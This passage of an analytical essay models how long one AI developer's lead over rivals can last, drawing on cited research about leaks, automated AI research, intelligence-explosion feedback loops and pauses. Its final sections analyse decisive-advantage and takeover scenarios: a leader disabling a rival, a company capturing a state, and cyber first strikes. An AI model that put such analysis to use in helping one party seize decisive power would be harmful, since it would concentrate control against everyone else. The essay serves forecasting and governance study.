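This is consistent with the formula (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)*D*, in which a faster pace leaves the lead in time unchanged, because the formula describes a lead that the developer keeps renewing, while Kokotajlo's leader starts with a hoard built up when progress was slower. After the speed-up, that hoard soon provides very little lead time. If nothing ever leaks, the leader in the example then regains about 19 days of lead per year and would need half a century to get back to three years. A developer that makes a small share of advances can't sustain a long lead, however fast progress is.

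Whether the correction defeats the original conclusion depends on what a developer needs for dominance. One commenter suggested that the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that this could be right. On that view, a faster pace neither hurts nor helps the leader, because it still has 30 extra ideas. If dominance takes 300 extra ideas, a lead of 30 is too small at either pace.

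Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The arrival model makes this look optimistic. If the strongest rival has 10%, the corporation's lead is a fifth of the exclusivity period. For an 18-month period, that is 3.6 months, or 0.3 years. This is the bottom of Kokotajlo's range and would be enough only if progress were 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Growth in computing power would reduce the lead further.

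Rivals could also pool their ideas. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and he added that a successful coalition is really just another project. But pooling would increase the rivals' share of advances. If B, which makes 20% of advances, shared everything with a developer that makes 15%, the pair would have 35% and be about two weeks ahead of A.

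### A model in which diffusion depends on the gap

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a leader and a follower to study how long a pause in AI development could last. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap every month. With constant research speeds the gap settles at

resting gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace)/δ

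This is the edge formula of the arrival model with 1/δ in place of *D*. In Gan's main calibration, δ is 10.6% a month, which corresponds to an average delay of 9.4 months. Gan's follower is six months behind, much more than B's 27 days, because it does little research of its own and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan chose δ to match the six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so 10.6% is not an independent measurement.

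Catch-up time, or how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, is more useful than the lag for judging a lead. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and must cover the rest with its own slow research. That is why Gan's follower needs twelve months to close a six-month lag. Measured lags may therefore understate the lead over rivals that depend heavily on copying.

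A follower that was six months behind but had the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the gap itself. Growth in computing power also shortens the catch-up time, even if the gap stays the same. After both sides have paused for two years, Gan's original follower could close the gap in 5.7 months.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The arrival model adds up the values of innovations. If some innovations only work together, a developer may hold several exclusive ones and gain nothing until it gets the last one. That last innovation is worth as much as the whole set, and whoever finds it has a large private advantage for as long as it stays exclusive. Small innovations would therefore behave like large ones in the model. A developer with 30% of advances would find the last innovation about 30% of the time, so the average lead would change little, but large leads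 would be much more common.

Discoveries may also come in clusters, because one idea often suggests the next to the people who know it. Suppose that the 20 innovations a year come in four groups of five, and that whichever developer finds one innovation in a group finds the other four at the same time. A still has 4.5 exclusive innovations on average, but it has none 41% of the time, compared with 1% when innovations arrive separately. If rivals instead tend to find the same idea at about the same time, *D* is shorter, and so is the lead.

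Success can bring further success. Kokotajlo's review notes that a project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily, that extra users may supply it with data, and that large companies sometimes lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Suppose that every year of lead raises the difference in shares by *k*. The lead from methods is then

lead in time = (initial difference in shares) × *D*/(1 − *kD*)

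If a year of lead would add 20 percentage points, *k* is 0.2, and A's lead grows only from 27 to 32 days. The lead grows without limit when *kD* reaches 1. With nine months of exclusivity, each month of lead would have to add 11 percentage points for this to happen, which seems implausible. With four years, about 2 points per month would be enough. This feedback could therefore plausibly make a developer dominant only if it can keep its methods secret for years.

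The evidence so far points to catching up instead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed ratings from LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. It related each developer's improvement at a new release to its previous gap from the best rival in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. A gap 10 points larger was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases.

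If a developer released a model every three months and closed 48% of the gap each time, a typical piece of the gap would last about six months. That figure is not a reliable estimate of *D*, because the regression removes both the general trend and each developer's usual strength in a category. The result is therefore mainly evidence that developers repair unusual weaknesses. Some of the catching up may also come from more computing power rather than from learning a rival's methods.

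Rivals may give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites economic models from the 1980s in which laggards become discouraged as the leader gets further ahead, though in other cases they overtake it. The paper also notes that a developer can build a larger lead before rivals respond if its internal models stay hidden for longer. In the arrival model, if the developers responsible for the other 50% of innovations stop work, A's share rises to 60% and B's to 40%, so A's lead doubles to 55 days. If exclusivity periods also double because fewer people are looking for the same ideas, the lead reaches 110 days.

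LM Arena shows no sign of such an exit. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Use also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, where the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure weights developers by their share of use, so a market split equally among five counts as five. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and the preferences between answers that LM Arena records may not reflect differences in research ability.

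The model also assumes that an innovation reaches all rivals at the same time. In practice, a strong laboratory may get it within months while others wait for years. The estimate is then too high for A's lead over its closest competitor and too low for its lead over the rest.

### Published estimates

Published figures for leads range from four months to about a year, and they measure different things:

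| Source | Who leads whom | Lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Closed over open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | Test scores |
| Epoch AI | American over Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Test scores |
| Gan | A leading over a following country | 6 months | Scenario assumption |
| AI Impacts (Kokotajlo) | First over second project | About 1 year | Judgement |

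All of these are longer than the 12-to-27-day leads in the main example. Test scores include the effect of computing power, and the first three rows compare a leader with followers that have fewer resources. The model's short leads are easier to reconcile with the near tie in June 2026 between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar resources.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize from advanced AI by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals would then have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. A 27-day lead would raise the chance only to about 35%, and an 84-day lead to 38%.

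No published estimate appears to derive a developer's lead from the number and size of its innovations and how long it kept them exclusive. Such an estimate would need a list of important AI methods, including unpublished ones, with the date when each developer first used them, and a measurement of how much computation each method saved at the scales used at the time. Studies of training efficiency supply some of the savings, but most of the dates are in companies' private records. A former employee or an outside auditor with access to several companies' records could probably estimate *D* better than any public data allow.

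## What automated AI research could do to a lead

In the arrival model, a developer's share of advances stays the same from year to year. This simplification is reasonable while people do the research, but it fails once a developer's own AI models do much of it. Better AI models would then raise the developer's share of advances, and the extra advances would further improve its models.

Suppose again that a field makes 100 advances a year, of which A makes 30, B makes 20 and other developers make the remaining 50, and that each advance stays exclusive to its developer for nine months. Now suppose AI makes A's research ten times as productive while everyone else continues at the same rate. A then makes 300 of the field's 370 advances a year, or 81%, and B's share falls to 5%. Ignoring growth in computing power, A's lead over B rises from 27 days to 6.8 months.

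In this model, A's lead in time can never exceed nine months, however productive A becomes, because B gets each of A's advances nine months later on average. A's lead in capability can grow without limit. The field now moves 3.7 times as fast, so A's 6.8-month lead equals about 25 months of progress at the old pace.

### The same three months at ten times the pace

Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year on the capabilities index, so a three-month lead today amounts to 3.5 points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would amount to 35 points, almost exactly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which took OpenAI a little over three years to cover. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, today's leader can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival can, and at the faster pace it could handle tasks 128 times as long.

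It is less clear that the lead would stay at three months. By Kokotajlo's correction, a lead that a developer built up earlier becomes shorter, measured in time, when everyone speeds up. The length of a lead that the developer keeps renewing depends on how long its advances stay exclusive. Kokotajlo had earlier argued that leaks would speed up less than research. When a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* raised this point again, Kokotajlo was unsure whether the effect would outweigh the shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations.

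Rivals with automated research would also rediscover A's ideas faster. Suppose that leaks alone would end A's exclusivity after 18 months on average, and that rediscovery alone would also take 18 months. Because the two rates add, exclusivity lasts nine months on average, the figure used above. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold but leaks do not, rediscovery alone takes 1.8 months and the exclusivity period falls to 1.6 months. With the original shares, A's lead drops from 27 days to five. Five days of research at the new pace produce as much progress as 50 days at the old one, so A's lead in capability less than doubles even though research is ten times faster.

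Automated research therefore helps a leader most while no rival has it. Once close rivals have it too, they rediscover the leader's advances faster, which offsets much of the gain.

### Forethought's analysis of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines how much faster research could become. Forethought is a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research while the number of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

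Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that can train a frontier model can then run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands in early 2025 and many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months with human researchers. As a rough guess, an automated workforce of that size might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

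Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, the model in that case reaches infinite efficiency eight months from the start.

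Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in a number *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, this gives

length of a doubling = length of the previous one × 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1.

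Past research by people provides a way to estimate *r*, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson take these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

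They consider image recognition the most relevant of the five, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. The estimate also uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and it measures the efficiency of training models, whereas the toy model is about the efficiency of running them.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

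### Experiments, training runs and the tasks left to people

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in this scenario the supply of chips is fixed. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them as software improves.

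Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may mislead researchers about what works at large scale, as they would have with the transformer, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

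If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, the developer with the most chips does the most research, and automation adds little to the advantage it already has. Otherwise, a developer with slightly better models could widen its lead over a rival with the same number of chips.

Time is also a limit, because a frontier training run can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it. Toby Ord, in a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, argues that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if each trip around the loop quickly shrinks towards taking no time. If every generation of models needs a three-month training run, a developer three months ahead is one generation ahead, however capable its AI researchers are.

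Until research is fully automated, the tasks AI can't do may matter most. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so doing some very well does not make up for neglecting the rest. The next table applies Jones's equation to the extreme case where AI does its share of tasks at almost no cost and the whole budget goes to people doing the others. "Strict" bottlenecks mean that research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. The looser case sets the equation's bottleneck parameter to −1.

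| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest speed-up, strict bottlenecks | Largest speed-up, looser bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

These are upper limits, and they leave out the computing power needed for experiments. They matter for a lead because they rise steeply as automation nears 100%. A developer whose AI can do 95% of tasks could do research two to four times as fast as one whose AI can do 90%, though their models might score nearly the same on most tests. At lower levels of automation, a five-point gap makes much less difference to research speed.

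*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which software can improve. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research work, but the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit progress. Greater capability expands the range of tasks AI can do, which spreads the same chips over more work. Neither improvement alone is enough to make progress self-sustaining. Progress becomes self-sustaining in about half (49%) of the paper's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random.

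Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. If so, a three-month lead would remain roughly as valuable as it is now.

### What the loop would do to a leader and a close follower

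To compare two developers using Eth and Davidson's equation, suppose that the leader automates all of its research three months before its follower, that both have the same number of chips, and that nothing leaks between them. Each developer's first software doubling after automation takes a month. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's, calculated from these assumptions.

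| Months after the leader automates | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the follower automates) | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 630 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 8 | No finite value |

With today's six-month doublings, a three-month lead corresponds to software only 1.4 times as good. The gap therefore grows several-fold even if progress later peters out. For a follower three months behind, the initial jump in speed matters almost as much as whether *r* is above 1, the question that discussions of an intelligence explosion concentrate on. If *r* is below 1, the gap starts to close as soon as the follower has automated its research too. If *r* is above 1, the gap widens dramatically until physical limits or a shortage of something else slows the leader down. Nobody knows where those limits are, so the figure of 630 means only "very large".

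The follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. But if the leader had 46% more computing power, as OpenAI had over Anthropic at the end of 2025, and research speed were proportional to computing power, each doubling would take the follower 46% longer. With *r* at 1.4, the leader's software would be a thousand times better than at the start after 4.8 months. The follower's would reach that level after ten, so the lead would have grown from three months to more than five. The real effect would be smaller, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

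Leaks could erase the lead. If someone stole the leader's newest model for the follower three months after automation, the fifteenfold gap would close in a day. As long as the thief has the chips to run the stolen model, the leader can't be ahead by much more than that model's age. Faster progress makes each theft more valuable, so rivals would have more reason to attempt it. A leader could respond by using its best models only internally.

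A leading developer might gain more from selling access to its models than from keeping them to itself. If those models can do AI research, selling access would speed up every customer's research, including a rival's, and so shorten the developer's lead. Refusing to sell would mean giving up the revenue that pays for its chips.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most specific measure of automated AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, it reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning carries out with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. These figures are self-reported, and they measure shares of work rather than gains in speed. If the other 74% takes as long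 as before and nothing can proceed without it, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude's 26% took no time at all.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor and that such a system is not inevitable. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

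Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. Progress sustains its own acceleration, in their model, if

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They set the effect of methods on capability at 6.5, meaning that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The product of these two numbers and the gain in research productivity per index point exceeds 1 if that gain is at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, a little over half of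 what the loop would need.

Modest changes in the inputs could reverse this conclusion. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. If methods improve by only 30% a year, the low figure mentioned earlier, the threshold rises to 64%. The 9% estimate is also uncertain, since workers in a METR survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, while Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect of each extra point has been increasing.

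Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper called its estimates "very loose" in a note (METR, 2026). They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they had considered, such as data or experiments.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. Suppose one developer gets 10% more research effort than its rival, perhaps by buying more chips. Without feedback, and with the values above, its methods would eventually be 10% better. With feedback at 0.6 of the threshold, better methods would produce more research, which would improve the methods further. If nothing leaked, the advantage would settle at about 26%, which is still small by any standard of dominance.

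Developers are putting more resources into automated research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If these efforts succeed, measurements from the summer of 2026 will soon be out of date. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

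### Pauses

A developer that pauses research while its rivals continue shortens its lead. If a follower does all its own research, as fast as the leader did before the pause, a three-month pause erases a three-month lead. A follower that depends on copying gains less from the pause, as in Gan's model.

How much of its advantage a leader loses by pausing depends on when it pauses. At today's pace, a leader that gave up three months would lose a software advantage of about 1.4-fold. Right after full automation, with *r* at 1.4, it would lose a fifteenfold advantage in the same three months. A developer that worries about both safety and its competitors therefore has a reason to slow down early, although the evidence of danger will probably be stronger later.

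The effect of a pause also depends on what the developer pauses. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept the model from customers, but a delayed release need not slow research if staff can keep using the model. Pausing training stops the next model from improving. Pausing the use of AI for research would set a leader back most in the scenario above, and outsiders would find it hardest to verify.

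If all developers pause together, the gap in capability stops growing but leaks continue. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 61% of the leader's private advances would still be private after a nine-month joint pause. A follower might therefore accept a joint pause more readily than a leader. Rules that bind only some developers could instead widen a lead. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favours, which would give that company a lead it had not earned through research.

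Between countries, computing power may matter more than the current lead in time. Avi Parrack, in work listed by Forethought, argues that the United States could probably slow down and still recover its lead, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power rather than models that are a few months ahead. If the efficiency of methods triples and computing power quadruples each year, a ninefold advantage is worth more than ten months of progress. An American pause would use up the lead in models but leave most of the chips in place, so American developers could move ahead again afterwards. Parrack thinks the main danger is two failures at once, such as a pause during which export controls on chips also break down. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project likewise expects Chinese chipmakers to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it considers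 the crucial period.

Several American companies would share such a national lead, so we can infer little from it about whether one of them could get far ahead of the others. They get their chips from many of the same suppliers.

### How long a lead has to last

Kokotajlo put a decisive lead at 0.3 to 3 years, based on military history since the Industrial Revolution, during which weapons have often become obsolete within a few decades. His estimate is for a whole great power. A company 30 years ahead in one technology would still need factories, raw materials and people from outside. A modern aircraft firm sent back to 1910, for example, would have struggled to find suitable fuel and alloys.

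According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano thought a major state could plausibly get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that getting that far ahead would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think this was plausible for a company, partly because a company needs money, equipment and other firms' technology, and gets them by selling what it makes. A company that kept its best technology to itself would fall behind competitors that sold theirs and reinvested the proceeds.

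Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a state without fighting it, by lobbying with the help of advanced AI, and that small groups have often taken over large institutions. He also expected investors to support a secretive leader for years. That fits today's developers, but Christiano's objection becomes stronger in a fast transition. If the economy around a secretive company doubled every year, funding that seemed enormous at the start would soon look ordinary.

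A calculation with three quantities can make the required length more precise. Philosophers have called the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future the polarity problem. In a simple model of it, the leader needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival needs a certain time to prepare a defence. The rival starts later by the length of its lag. The leader succeeds if

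attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes two, and the follower is three months behind, the follower's defence is ready after five months and both sides survive. If the attack takes four months, the leader wins. When attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, the leader wins even with almost no lag. The lead needed to win therefore depends on which technologies AI makes possible.

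Faster progress affects the attack time, the defence time and the lag differently. If AI prepares attacks and defences ten times as fast, the attack time in the first example falls to 0.6 months and the defence time to 0.2. If the lag stays at three months, the leader now wins easily. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 0.3 months, the defence is ready after 0.5 months and both survive as before. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if the lag shrinks less than the attack and defence times, which again depends on leaks and rediscovery.

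The model assumes that the leader wants to attack and that the rival begins with no defences. But existing states have armies, and some have nuclear weapons that they could use before an attacker finished its preparations. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that this prospect might tempt rivals to strike first. They also list reasons why progress in AI might not turn into power so quickly. Experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and capabilities may spread to others or favour defenders.

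Jordan Stone, Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, estimated the chances for one such route, in which the first party to expand industry into space shuts everyone else out. They gave about an 85% chance that this party would gain a large lead from which others could recover, and about a 5% chance that its lead would become decisive. These are judgements about a distant technology, but they suggest that even a large lead may be unlikely to become decisive.
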